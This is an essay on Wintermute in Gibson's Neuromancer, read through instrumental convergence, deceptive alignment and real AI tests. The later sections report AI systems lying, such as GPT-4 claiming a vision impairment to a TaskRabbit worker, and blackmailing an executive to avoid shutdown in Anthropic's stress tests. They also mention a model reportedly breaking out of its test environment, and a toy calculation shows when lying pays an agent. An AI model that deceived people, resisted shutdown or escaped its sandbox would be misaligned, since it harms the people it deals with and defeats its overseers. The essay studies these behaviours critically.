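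Gibson didn't know how the machines worked, which is a problem for anyone who reads the plot as a forecast, because a forecaster reasons from how machines work to what they will probably do. Some of Wintermute's features may be there because a thriller needed them. For example, Gibson was worried about coincidences, and a hidden AI that arranges everything conveniently explains why the right people keep turning up. He doesn't say he used Wintermute this way, but it would have been a natural solution.

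He has also played down his reputation for predicting the internet. In 2012 he acknowledged that the novel's cyberspace was not much like the early internet, according to an essay by Ali Rıza Taşkale that Longreads excerpts. In 2020 he told an audience that it was nothing like the internet of that time either, according to *Ciberespacio*, a 2026 essay in the newspaper Perfil.

If the novel teaches anything accurate about manipulation by an AI, it is more likely to be about the people being manipulated than about the machine. A novelist who knows no medicine may still describe accurately how a dying man treats his children. Gibson was interested in memory, and several of Wintermute's methods work through it. Wintermute gives Corto an edited past and builds Deane's office from Case's memories.

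### The insurgent

The philosopher Nick Land gave the most enthusiastic account of Wintermute as a rebel in his 1990s essay "Cybergothic". Land belonged to a circle of British writers who took up accelerationism and counted *Neuromancer* among their obsessions. D'Ancona's *Nick Land the dark magus of AI* describes accelerationism as the view that technology was evolving unstoppably and that humanity should embrace the speed and scale of the change.

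Land (2020), in *Kibergótika*, the Hungarian translation of his essay, presents the Turing Police as holding back the end of human history. They keep machine intelligence inactive and confine it through synthetic thought control, which Land names after Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer whose robots must obey built-in laws. Their protection lets history continue for a while, until Wintermute arrives from the future to correct the problem.

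Parts of this reading fit the novel well. The law caps the intelligence of AIs, and the Turing Police intend to put Wintermute on trial. Even the claim about the future has some basis. In chapter 9, Wintermute calls itself part of a "potential entity", so it is working on behalf of something that does not exist yet.

But Wintermute's drive seems to come from the past. If Case is right about Marie-France, Wintermute is carrying out a dead woman's instruction. Land could answer that it doesn't matter who supplied the drive, because he is describing the escape of machine intelligence in general rather than one AI's history. His theory would then stand, but it would leave out much of Wintermute's character in the novel, where it keeps telling Case that it is under a compulsion it can't explain.

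The ending also fits awkwardly with a story of insurrection. In chapter 24 Case asks the merged mind whether it is running the world now, and it replies, "Things aren't different. Things are things." Case spends most of his money on a new pancreas and liver, buys another deck and finds work. The merged mind has removed the evidence against the crew from the Turing Police's records, but Gibson doesn't show it freeing any other AI or overthrowing anyone. The change may be too large for Case to notice, but the book doesn't suggest this.

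Land no longer endorses this period of his work. Rios (2025) reports in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!* that Land describes his early writings as belonging to "another life", and that his later work differs mainly in its picture of what arrives from the future. This suggests that Land's view of the future shaped his reading at least as much as the novel did, though it doesn't make the reading wrong.

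### The employer and the asset

Other critics focus more on who works for whom. Almost everyone in *Neuromancer* works on short contracts for people they don't know, and several critics in the 1990s connected cyberpunk with the decline of the lifelong factory job. On this view, Wintermute is a boss that hires specialists for a single project, tells them only what they need to know, and deals with them through a middle manager, Armitage.

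Andrew Pilsch describes Molly as a freelance corporate employee whom Gibson likens to a smooth-shelled insect living in service of the hive. His best example is Armitage, a "corporate zombie" whose smile means no more than the twitch of an antenna. The comparison fits Armitage better than Molly, who often acts independently. She investigates her employer, secretly poisons a colleague's drugs as insurance, and leaves Case at the end because she wants to.

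A passage in chapter 17 supports this reading. Case reflects that power in his world means corporate power, and that the multinationals have become a kind of immortal organism. Killing a dozen executives would achieve nothing, because others would replace them and take over the corporate memory. Tessier-Ashpool strikes him as different, an old-fashioned clan that has gone as mad as its founder. He wonders whether the wasps' nest Wintermute showed him is a better image of the multinationals than of the family.

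A second version treats Wintermute as property. *Who the AI Works For*, an essay published by HackerNoon, argues that Wintermute wants more freedom inside the order that owns it and is not a revolutionary figure. The essay describes Wintermute's plot as "a corporate governance problem" because the AI is "trying to get promoted past the people who own it".

"Governance" is a fitting word because Wintermute makes decisions for the Tessier-Ashpools, who are often in frozen sleep. Its position is like that of a steward left in charge of an estate, with access to the bank account, while the family is abroad for ten years. If he spends the money on a project of his own, the family may not find out until they come home. Outsiders can't detect Wintermute's own projects either, since, as the Flatline points out, they can't tell its moves from the company's.

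"Promoted" is the weak part of the claim, because someone who wants a promotion expects to be there to enjoy the new job, while Wintermute expects to stop existing. It also shows no interest in profit or in running the family firm. After the merger, the combined mind tells Case that it is the matrix, "the sum total of the works".

Gibson's remarks give the economic reading only indirect support. In a 1993 Los Angeles Times interview, *William Gibson's Second Sight*, he called making ever more machines "one of the functions of late-stage capitalism" and said it was "more like the machines have won". But he was talking about machines in general, nine years after the novel came out, and he worried that people were becoming machines. That worry fits Armitage, and perhaps the sleeping family, better than an AI that wants to get free.

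### The demon

Michèle, a Turing agent, makes the case for reading Wintermute as a demon when she arrests Case in chapter 13. She tells him he is worse than a fool because he has "no care for your species". People have dreamed of pacts with demons for thousands of years, she says, and "Only now are such things possible." She asks what his price would be "for aiding this thing to free itself and grow".

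The rest of the novel gives her some support. Wintermute offers a desperate man the one thing he wants, on worse terms than he expected. The novel also includes the secret word, Neuromancer's talk of calling up demons by name, and the Zion founders' worry about false prophets.

Mark Fisher (1999), a member of Land's circle, called a section of his doctoral thesis "Wintermutation: Neuromancer as Sorcerous Narrative". Yadav's *Cyberpunk's not dead*, a study of Gibson's first three novels, treats their spiritual motifs alongside the technological ones and argues that both are still relevant. Critics therefore took the language of magic seriously, and it overlapped with Land's reading. Land agrees with Michèle that Wintermute is breaking out of human control, but he welcomes what she considers a catastrophe.

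Calling it a pact is misleading because Case never agreed to the terms. Faust, the scholar who sells his soul in the German legend, knows what he is signing, whereas Case learns about the poison only after the surgery. Michèle blames him as though he could simply have refused, but the poison in his arteries is one reason he can't, and the only choice she has offered him is to testify or be shot.

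Wintermute also keeps its bargain, whereas the devil in such stories usually tries to cheat. The merged mind puts large sums in Swiss accounts for Case and Molly. In chapter 24, Molly explains to Case that it dealt with the poison by reaching so deep into his head that his own brain made the enzyme. This is a strange way to keep a promise, and perhaps the most demonic thing in the book.

Michèle's speech is more convincing as a criticism of Case than as a description of Wintermute. In chapter 23 Case shouts that he has "no idea at all" what will happen if Wintermute wins, but that it will change something. Even a reader who doesn't believe in demons can think this a poor reason for Case to release a powerful mind whose plans he doesn't know. Nothing terrible happens in the coda, but Case couldn't have known that beforehand.

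### The alien mind

When Case asks about Wintermute's motives in chapter 10, the Flatline tells him there is a "Real motive problem, with an AI." Case replies that Wintermute obviously isn't human. The Flatline thinks he has missed the point and repeats that it is *not human*, "And you can't get a handle on it." The Flatline adds that it isn't human either, but responds like one. It doubts that it would ever write Case a poem, and says that Wintermute might, but that this still wouldn't make Wintermute human.

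The argument is that human-sounding behaviour is weak evidence of human motives. If Wintermute wrote a poem, for example, that would show only that it could write poems. The Flatline has a dead man's jokes and grudges because it is a copy of him, so Case can guess what it will want. Wintermute can talk the same way by using the Finn's persona, but it isn't a copy of the Finn, so his wants don't explain what it says.

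Some early admirers of the novel responded to this strangeness. In his introduction to the interview, McCaffery writes that the information systems in the matrix breed into structures that are "above all" non-human. A late-1980s article in Spin says that much of the appeal of Gibson's first three novels lies in how people come to terms with a "terrifyingly new form of consciousness" in the network. It adds that nobody programmed this presence in. That description fits Wintermute poorly, since a named person commissioned it and a corporation owns it, but it fits what comes after the merger somewhat better.

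The Flatline undermines its own warning moments after giving it, by making a guess about the hardwired shackles that turns out to be nearly right. The Turing agents also work out roughly what Wintermute is doing. By the end, Case knows Wintermute's goal, method and likely next move well enough to work with it.

A defender could reply that knowing what something is after is different from understanding why it cares. A beekeeper can tell when a colony is about to swarm without knowing what it is like to be a bee. This is fair, but Wintermute doesn't know why it cares either. The Flatline suggests that Wintermute has reasons people cannot grasp, while Wintermute's own account suggests that it has a drive and no further reason. That would be odd but not beyond human understanding, since people also have urges they can describe but not justify.

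The merged mind fits the Flatline's warning better. When Case asks what it does, it says it talks to its own kind, and that nobody could recognise the signals from Alpha Centauri until it existed. It answers Case politely but tells him almost nothing that would help him guess what it will do next.

### Whether a compelled AI can free itself

These readings differ on whether an AI that obeys a compulsion left by a dead designer is freeing itself. In the coda, Case combines compulsion and freedom, apparently without noticing any tension, when he thinks of "the compulsion that had driven the thing to free itself". Land and Michèle emphasise the freedom. Critics who favour the economic reading are more doubtful, since they see Wintermute as a piece of property trying to improve its position. A reader who takes the Flatline's warning seriously might say that "free" is a human word, and that we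 learn little about Wintermute by applying it.

One argument against seeing Wintermute as liberated is that Marie-France chose its goal. A clockwork bird built to peck at its cage door until the door opens does get out, but only by doing what its maker designed it to do. Wintermute is far more inventive than the bird, but only in how it pursues its goal, and there is no sign that it could give that goal up.

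But people don't choose their deepest wants either. A prisoner who tunnels out because he can't bear to be indoors didn't choose that aversion, and may have got it from his father, but we would still say he escaped. If an unchosen drive ruled out freeing oneself, hardly anyone would ever have freed themselves.

I think the prisoner is the better comparison for Wintermute's restraints. The law, the hardwiring and the missing word stop Wintermute from doing something it is trying to do, and the merger removes them. We can say that Wintermute escapes its restraints without knowing where its drive came from.

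In the phrase "free itself", "itself" is harder to justify than "free", because an escaped prisoner still exists after the escape and Wintermute may not. If the merged mind is a new individual, Wintermute has freed somebody else. That mind shows no sign of the old compulsion, so Wintermute may have produced a mind freer than itself, which neither a slave's revolt nor a promotion describes. If Wintermute survives as part of the larger mind, as it also claims, then "free itself" is closer to the truth. Gibson leaves both possibilities open.

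### The television series and the news

A television adaptation has brought the novel new readers. Apple gives its release date as January 22, 2027. According to BroadwayWorld's *NEUROMANCER Series on Apple TV+ to Star Callum Turner in Cyberpunk Adaptation*, the series will have ten episodes, with two released on the first day and the last on March 19. Graham Roland and JD Dillard created the series, and Gibson is an executive producer.

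The series may take a position on where Wintermute came from. Carter (2026), in *'Neuromancer' Wants to Be More Than the Book's Legacy*, lists Wintermute's origins and a larger Tessier-Ashpool story among the series' departures from the novel. The showrunners' quoted remarks are about the look and feel of the series, not how they understand the AI. Dillard says Gibson talked them through the whole book, including what he had wanted to do and couldn't.

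If the series shows Marie-France building the drive into Wintermute, it will confirm Case's guess, but only within the series. Gibson made a similar point in a 2024 statement quoted in The A.V. Club's *William Gibson defends Neuromancer trailer from cyberspace critics*. He said that he had no veto, that the adaptation was its makers' creation, and that it wasn't going to "be the book".

The showrunners also avoid treating the novel as a forecast. Roland told an interviewer that they didn't want its world to feel like a certain number of years after ours, and Dillard wants viewers to feel what it was like to read the book in 1984. Some of the press does treat it as a forecast. CzechCrunch's *Před 40 lety předpověděl současnost AI pomocí psacího stroje* (2026) credits Gibson in its title with predicting today's AI on a typewriter. It opens with the news that an OpenAI system had broken out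 of its test environment and attacked outside systems, and compares this with the novel's AI, which slips free of its assignment and escapes its creators. Perfil likewise describes Gibson's AIs as searching for freedom.

The comparison holds at a general level, since in both cases an AI crosses a boundary that people had set for it. But Wintermute can't break out by attacking computers, so it needs Case, Molly and 3Jane. It also probably doesn't escape its creators. It defies Ashpool and the law, but the woman who commissioned it probably wanted it to merge. *CzechCrunch* in effect adopts the insurgent reading, in which the AI's aims are its own and its makers are its opponents. The novel is mostly about a drive that a designer put there on purpose, which is a different problem from a system that does something its designers never intended.

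## Is Wintermute a portrait of instrumental manipulation?

Many readers now see Wintermute as an early picture of a danger that AI safety researchers described later, in which a machine manipulates people without malice because they stand between it and its goal. According to the website Metavert, Wintermute arranges the whole plot to get round the legal limits on AI, "manipulating humans as instruments in its own liberation". This reading is easier to test as an argument:

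1. Wintermute has one fixed final goal, the merger.
2. Its limits stop it from reaching that goal alone.
3. People can remove those limits.
4. Wintermute gives people's welfare no weight of its own.
5. So it manipulates people whenever that works best.

The first four claims are about one fictional character, and the novel can support or undermine them. The step from them to the conclusion relies on a general idea about agents with goals, which researchers call instrumental convergence.

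### Instrumental convergence

The first well-known statement of the idea was *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), in which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain drives. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being turned off, because it can't play chess while off, and it would try to break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources. He also expected such systems to improve themselves and to protect their goals from alteration. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, said the argument about being turned off is so simple that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends.

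The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds, roughly, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about counting grains of sand.

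Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that an agent might resist. He pointed out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The distinction matters for *Neuromancer* because Wintermute's compulsion is its final goal, while Omohundro's drives correspond to the things it seeks on the way, such as money and secrecy.

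Manipulation is not on either man's list. It follows only if people control something the agent needs, but they often do. A woman who wants to sail round the world and a man who wants to open a bakery may both need a loan, which gives them both a reason to flatter the same bank manager, even if neither enjoys flattery or wishes the manager ill.

In his talk, Omohundro also discussed an AI whose designers try to stop it from improving itself. If improvement serves its goals, he said, it will treat any barriers "as problems to solve". Even if the designers gave it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build "proxy agents" to do the computations it cannot do itself. Wintermute is in a similar position. Its builders made it unable to know the word, so it gets Molly and 3Jane to handle the word for it. But Omohundro's proxies are machines the AI builds for the task, while Wintermute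 has to use people who already have their own goals. Of these people, only Armitage comes close to being a proxy in Omohundro's sense.

How far real systems will behave this way is a separate question. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to put the idea into mathematical form and described the earlier arguments as intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". A more hostile 2018 blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, sums up Omohundro's view as the claim that for goal-seeking systems the goals will always justify the means. "Always" goes too far, since Omohundro defined his drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A designer could counteract them, for example by making the system care about the people it affects, so the argument about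 Wintermute needs a premise about welfare.

### Testing the premises

The novel strongly supports the claim that Wintermute has one fixed final goal. Wintermute hides a key twenty years before it can use it, and it asks for nothing beyond the merger. Its wish to be part of "something bigger" is consistent with this, because in the novel that is just another description of the merger.

Its limits also block that goal, but it can still do a great deal alone. It kills the Turing agents and broadcasts codes that make the villa's security mistake Maelcum's tug for an expected ship. It needs people only for certain steps, above all for getting the word to the terminal.

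People do remove Wintermute's limits, but they nearly fail. "You guys, you're a pain," Wintermute tells Case in chapter 17. In chapter 18, Riviera explains part of the difficulty to Molly, saying that Wintermute cannot really understand them. "He has his profiles, but those are only statistics," Riviera says. He claims to have a quality that nobody can measure, perversity, which he defines as enjoyment of the gratuitous act. He tells her she will not get the word, and smashes a glass into one of her lenses.

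Riviera is flattering himself, since his habit of betrayal was on file and Molly had prepared for it, though she is captured anyway. An agent that steers people by predicting their behavior will sometimes lose control of them, so it has reason to prefer simpler methods when they are available.

It is harder to tell whether Wintermute gives people's welfare any weight. The strongest evidence that it doesn't is that it killed the boy after he had hidden the key. The ending is the best evidence on the other side, because Case and Molly receive their money and Case loses the toxin sacs, although nobody needs Case or Molly any longer. Bostrom warned that an AI that cooperates for instrumental reasons could turn on people as soon as cooperation no longer serves its goals, but nothing like this happens to the crew.

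However, by then the merged mind is in charge, and it contains Neuromancer as well as Wintermute, so its generosity may not be Wintermute's. The payments also cost it almost nothing. Bostrom mentioned another possibility, that an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others would trust it, but he added that they would have to be able to check that it had. Case can't check, so making itself honest would not have helped Wintermute win his trust.

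Wintermute also doesn't manipulate people at every opportunity. It pays Molly, and it first approached Case by telephone under its own name. It also told Molly that it had killed the boy, though it is hard to see how this helped. These cases don't refute the safety reading, but its conclusion needs rewording. An agent that cares only about its goal should have no preference for manipulation and should use whatever works, which will sometimes be a wage or a truthful explanation.

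### When manipulation pays

An invented example shows how much the success rates matter. Suppose an AI wants a night porter to unlock a door, and getting through is worth 100 points to it. If it asks openly, he agrees 40 per cent of the time and comes to no harm. If it lies that his daughter is trapped inside, he unlocks the door 70 per cent of the time, but the lie does him 60 points of harm whether or not he unlocks it.

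Let *w* be the weight the AI gives to his harm, meaning the number of its own points it would give up to spare him one point. The two options are then worth:

- asking: 0.40 × 100 = 40
- lying: 0.70 × 100 − 60*w* = 70 − 60*w*

They are equal when *w* is 0.5. Below that weight the AI lies, and above it the AI asks.

| Weight on the porter's harm | Value of asking | Value of lying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
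| 0 | 40 | 70 | Lie |
| 0.25 | 40 | 55 | Lie |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | Either |
| 0.75 | 40 | 25 | Ask |

In general, the AI switches from lying to asking when the weight it gives the porter's welfare exceeds the extra chance of success from lying, multiplied by the value of the goal and divided by the harm. If getting through the door were worth 1,000 points instead of 100, the weight would have to exceed 5 before the AI asked. So an AI could care a lot about the porter and still lie to him if it cared far more about the door. The argument therefore doesn't need the premise that Wintermute gives people's welfare no weight. An agent that cares so much about one thing would behave in much the same way if it gave their welfare a small weight.

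An AI that gives the porter's interests no weight won't necessarily manipulate him either. If he were suspicious and the lie worked only 30 per cent of the time, the AI would ask him instead. An AI that deals with the same person repeatedly must also allow for the risk that he finds out. If that risk cut the lie's success rate from 70 to 60 per cent, the AI would switch from lying to asking once the weight reached one third. Wintermute has this problem with Case, who resents being handled and several times does the opposite of what it wants.

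By the same calculation, the boy's death is better evidence of how much Wintermute cares about people than its lies are. Suppose that leaving him alive would have lowered the chance of the merger by one in a thousand, that the merger is worth 100 points, and that his death counts as 1,000 points of harm. Killing him then gains Wintermute 0.1 points, so it would kill him only if it gave the harm to him less than 0.0001 of the weight it gave its own goal. An agent that lied to the porter might still care about him nearly half as much as about its own goal, but on these figures one that killed the boy hardly cared about him at all. The figures are made up, but the comparison holds as long as the death was a great harm and the risk it removed was small. Even so, no such act could prove that the weight is exactly zero.

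### Does the theory fit Wintermute?

Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off, while Wintermute pursues the merger even though it expects to cease. Both fit the theory, which treats survival only as a means. Bostrom wrote that designers might build an agent that places no final value on its own survival, but that it would still usually try to survive so that it could work towards its goal. The robot always has a reason to stay on because it can always play another game of chess. The merger happens only once, so Wintermute has a reason to survive only until then. Before the merger, it hides from the Turing Police and kills the agents who are taking a witness to its trial.

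Something similar applies to its goals. A system's goals are its "most precious part", according to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), and a chess robot would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. The merged mind seems to have lost Wintermute's compulsion, which would be a disaster for an agent with work still to do, but Wintermute loses it upon succeeding. Wintermute has little besides its goal to preserve, and Bostrom suggested that keeping the same goal might be a large part of what survival means for software that can easily change its body, memories and personality.

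A more serious difficulty is that Wintermute's installed goal, to join a larger mind, is already a kind of growth. Bostrom and Omohundro made the surprising claim that even an AI that cares only about chess or sand will seek power. Wintermute's attempt to break the limits on its intelligence follows directly from its goal, so it doesn't support the idea that agents with other goals would do the same.

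The instrumentally convergent parts of Wintermute's behaviour are the steps it takes toward the merger that it would also take toward a very different goal. If Marie-France had instead given it a compulsion to build a cathedral on the moon, and the law forbade that too, it would probably have no use for the word or the talking head. But it would still need money, secrecy and people to do physical work, and it would still have reason to get rid of witnesses.

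Bostrom expected many agents to seek greater intelligence because it would help them get what they want. A better understanding of Riviera would certainly have helped Wintermute, but it never tries to become more intelligent in order to bring about the merger. It becomes more intelligent, if at all, only by merging. The novel therefore illustrates some of Bostrom's convergent goals well but leaves out the one that a reader of its plot might expect to find first.

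If Case is right that Marie-France built in Wintermute's compulsion, the AI pursued what its designer wanted for decades after her death. It would then not be an example of misalignment, the usual worry of safety researchers, in which an AI pursues something its designers did not want. Bostrom listed three ways of predicting what an AI will want, and the novel has a rough example of each. The first is to ask what competent designers intended, as Case does with Wintermute. The second is to look at the person whose mind the AI copies, which works for the Flatline. The third is to work out what almost any agent would need, which is how the Turing Police might have guessed that an AI with a secret would try to hide its money.

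I think this objection largely succeeds against calling Wintermute a misaligned AI, at least with respect to Marie-France. Ashpool and the Turing Police would have disagreed, but an AI can't be aligned with everyone when members of the family murder each other. The objection is much weaker against the claim that Wintermute manipulates people instrumentally. A designer can give an AI exactly the goal she intends and still forget to tell it what it must not do to reach it. Nothing suggests that Marie-France wanted anyone to kill a child over a key. If she left out any concern for bystanders, her design was at fault, and it was the sort of design Omohundro's paper warned about.

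### Why "deceptive alignment" is the wrong label

The term "deceptively aligned" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four colleagues, and its meaning is narrower than it sounds. Readers who know some of the safety literature may be tempted to apply it to Wintermute because Wintermute serves its owners while plotting against them.

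Hubinger and his colleagues were discussing trained systems. In training, an automatic process repeatedly adjusts a system to do better at an objective its developers have chosen. This process might produce a system with a different objective. If that system understood its situation, it might do well at the developers' objective only to keep training from changing it, and then pursue its own objective once it was safe to do so. Similarly, a trainee who plans to rob the bank that employs him might follow every rule during his probation to avoid being dismissed.

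Hubinger and his colleagues thought a system would behave like this only if it cared about what happens after later rounds of training, understood that a process was selecting it for its performance, and expected the threat of modification to end eventually.

Like the trainee, Wintermute hides its plan from people who would stop it. But Gibson describes no training process that rewards Wintermute for good behaviour or alters its goals when it behaves badly. A person apparently gave Wintermute its goal deliberately, so the goal didn't arise as an unwanted by-product. Wintermute also faces destruction or a trial, which gives it a reason to hide but not to earn a good record.

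Wintermute also fails to look well behaved. Ashpool already knew from the corporation's computers that something was wrong with the AIs, and the people Wintermute deals with most closely know that it is an AI with plans of its own. It deceives some people and conceals things from others. The term "instrumental manipulation" describes this behaviour without implying anything about how Wintermute's goal arose.

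### How early the portrait is

*Neuromancer* appeared twenty-four years before Omohundro's paper and twenty-eight before Bostrom's. Metavert credits the novel with anticipating debates about AI governance "with remarkable specificity", though most of the elements were already available by 1984.

In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need to make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction made this point, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously. Good anticipated the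 fear behind the Turing Police, but he did not describe a machine manipulating people to get free, and Wintermute does not design a successor.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the basis of a 1970 film, an American defence computer discovers that the Soviet Union has one too and insists on a link with it. The two machines join and take control of the world. Their union closely resembles Wintermute's merger, but Colossus commands nuclear missiles and rules by open threats. People do most of the deceiving, including the computer's designer, who pretends to have a lover so that he can pass messages to his colleagues in private. The contrast suggests that Wintermute manipulates people partly because it is weak, since an agent that can threaten everyone at once has less need to learn what each person wants.

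HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), fits Omohundro's account of self-protection better than Wintermute does. When it learns that two astronauts are thinking of disconnecting it, it kills one and refuses to let the other back into the ship, telling him that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. It also conceals the mission's purpose from them. But HAL already runs the ship and doesn't need to recruit anybody, so it has little reason to patiently manipulate individuals, as Wintermute does for much of *Neuromancer*.

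The closest precedent is Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), published three years before *Neuromancer*, in which an AI hides its nature and uses hackers' ambitions to gain power. A figure called the Mailman recruits hackers in a shared virtual world by promising them real political power. He answers only by written message and after long delays. The heroes eventually discover that the Mailman is a security program its government makers had abandoned, and that it delayed its replies because it could not imitate a person in live conversation. True names matter in both stories, but in Vinge's they belong to the hackers, who are in danger if anyone learns who they are.

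So the claim is false if "early" means first. Gibson added detail about how the AI influences people. The Mailman offers its recruits much the same thing, while Wintermute finds a different approach for almost everyone. It also starts influencing 3Jane when she is very young. In chapter 19 she remembers thinking as a small child that there were ghosts in the corporation's computers. In the coda, Case imagines Wintermute as one of these ghosts, whispering to her and slowly turning her away from the role her family had given her.

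Gibson also avoided the mistake, which Bostrom later warned against, of assuming that a nonhuman mind would have human desires. Bostrom's example, borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, was old magazine covers that showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had given the alien their own tastes without asking why it would share them. Wintermute talks like a man from New York, but it never seeks revenge or admiration, and it wants wealth only to pay for the job.

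### Whether safety researchers drew on Wintermute

The evidence that Wintermute influenced safety research is thin. Omohundro built his 2008 talk around a chess robot, and Bostrom's 2012 paper uses imaginary machines that make paperclips or calculate the digits of pi. Neither discusses Wintermute. Good's influence is much easier to trace, since Vinge quoted his essay in a widely read 1993 article on the technological singularity and Bostrom quoted it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Omohundro and Bostrom may well have read Gibson, as many people in computing did, but the resemblance doesn't show that the novel led to their theories, since both could have come from asking what a clever machine would do if people stood in its way.

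*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) uses 824 films, television series, novels and scientific books as the source for questions about what an AI or robot should do at a critical moment. The decisions made in the original stories matched what human judges wanted only 21.2 per cent of the time. This result reflects fiction more than machines, because a story in which the computer always behaves sensibly would often have no plot.

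Their method also shows how loosely research can be connected to the stories it uses. Sermanet and his colleagues asked a language model to recall the scenes instead of working from the original texts, and they acknowledge that it got some of them wrong. For example, in its version of *The Terminator*, the military computer Skynet launches its nuclear attack to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself.

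## What tests and incidents show about real AI systems

Real AI systems have lied to people, threatened them and invented false identities to finish a task. These systems are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Most were running as agents, meaning other software let them send email, run code or browse the web without a person approving each step. Researchers wrote many of the scenarios, so it matters how much of each result came from the model and how much from the people testing it.

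### GPT-4 and the hired worker

The best-known early case comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a vision impairment. Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* reported that the model had deceived a real human "in order to get what it wanted done".

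ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a redacted transcript the testers published later, shows people doing much of the planning. The testers told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire someone to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 on it and a fake name, Mary Brown. A researcher did the browsing, typing what GPT-4 asked for and describing each page to it. The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 met another CAPTCHA when it tried to log in, and it proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced this idea with a better one, that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs.

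GPT-4 wrote the lie itself. Before acting, it reasoned in text that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. The published text contains no instruction to lie, although ARC Evals removed the exact wording of its prompts, and the fake name was a fairly strong hint to deceive. The worker solved the CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10 per cent tip. By then the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher stopped the test.

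Like Wintermute, GPT-4 needed a person to do a step it couldn't. But Wintermute spent years finding the right people, while GPT-4 got its plan from the prompt and needed a researcher to suggest asking the same worker again.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined threats in its 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment". Palat describes the main scenario in *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Claude Opus 4 had access to the email of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. The messages showed that the company was going to shut the model down and that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, was having an affair. The model was also instructed to consider the long-term consequences of its actions.

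Anthropic ran versions of this test on 16 models from several companies. According to The Daily Star's *Anthropic finds most top AI models resort to blackmail in stress tests*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek's R1 in 79 per cent. In adapted versions of the scenario, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick blackmailed the executive 12 per cent of the time, OpenAI's o3 9 per cent and its o4-mini 1 per cent. Because the researchers designed the test to make blackmail the model's only way to stay in operation, these figures don't estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

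*Agentic Misalignment* also varied the reason for the threat. Models sometimes blackmailed the executive even when their replacement would have had the same goals. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) stresses this result, which is hard to explain by instrumental convergence, since an agent that cared only about its goal should not mind handing the work to a successor with the same goal. Wintermute fits the theory better than the models do in this respect, because it accepts its own end for the sake of the merger.

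*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* proposes that the models were responding to a threat to themselves. On this account, a model usually complies because compliance keeps it safe, and it turns to coercion when compliance can't prevent a shutdown. The result fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the models were continuing a familiar kind of story.

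### The influence of science fiction

Anthropic's researchers now favour something like the simpler explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the company's later training had mostly failed to prevent such behaviour, rather than accidentally rewarding it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, with almost no examples of the model acting as an agent. When Claude 4 was put in charge of a company's email, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text about how an AI in such a story behaves. The researchers think much of this came from science fiction.

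One of their experiments supports this directly. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, as though the safety training applied only to the Claude character. They also found that training models on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a larger set of such stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

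Fiction may therefore have influenced AI systems more clearly than the theory of AI safety. The evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that bad stories caused the blackmail, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also tested stories in bulk, so their results don't show whether any particular novel, such as *Neuromancer*, made a difference.

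Their other results suggest that showing a model the right behaviour is not enough. Training on thousands of examples in which an assistant declined to do something similar only reduced the rate of misconduct across three tests from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

### Newer models

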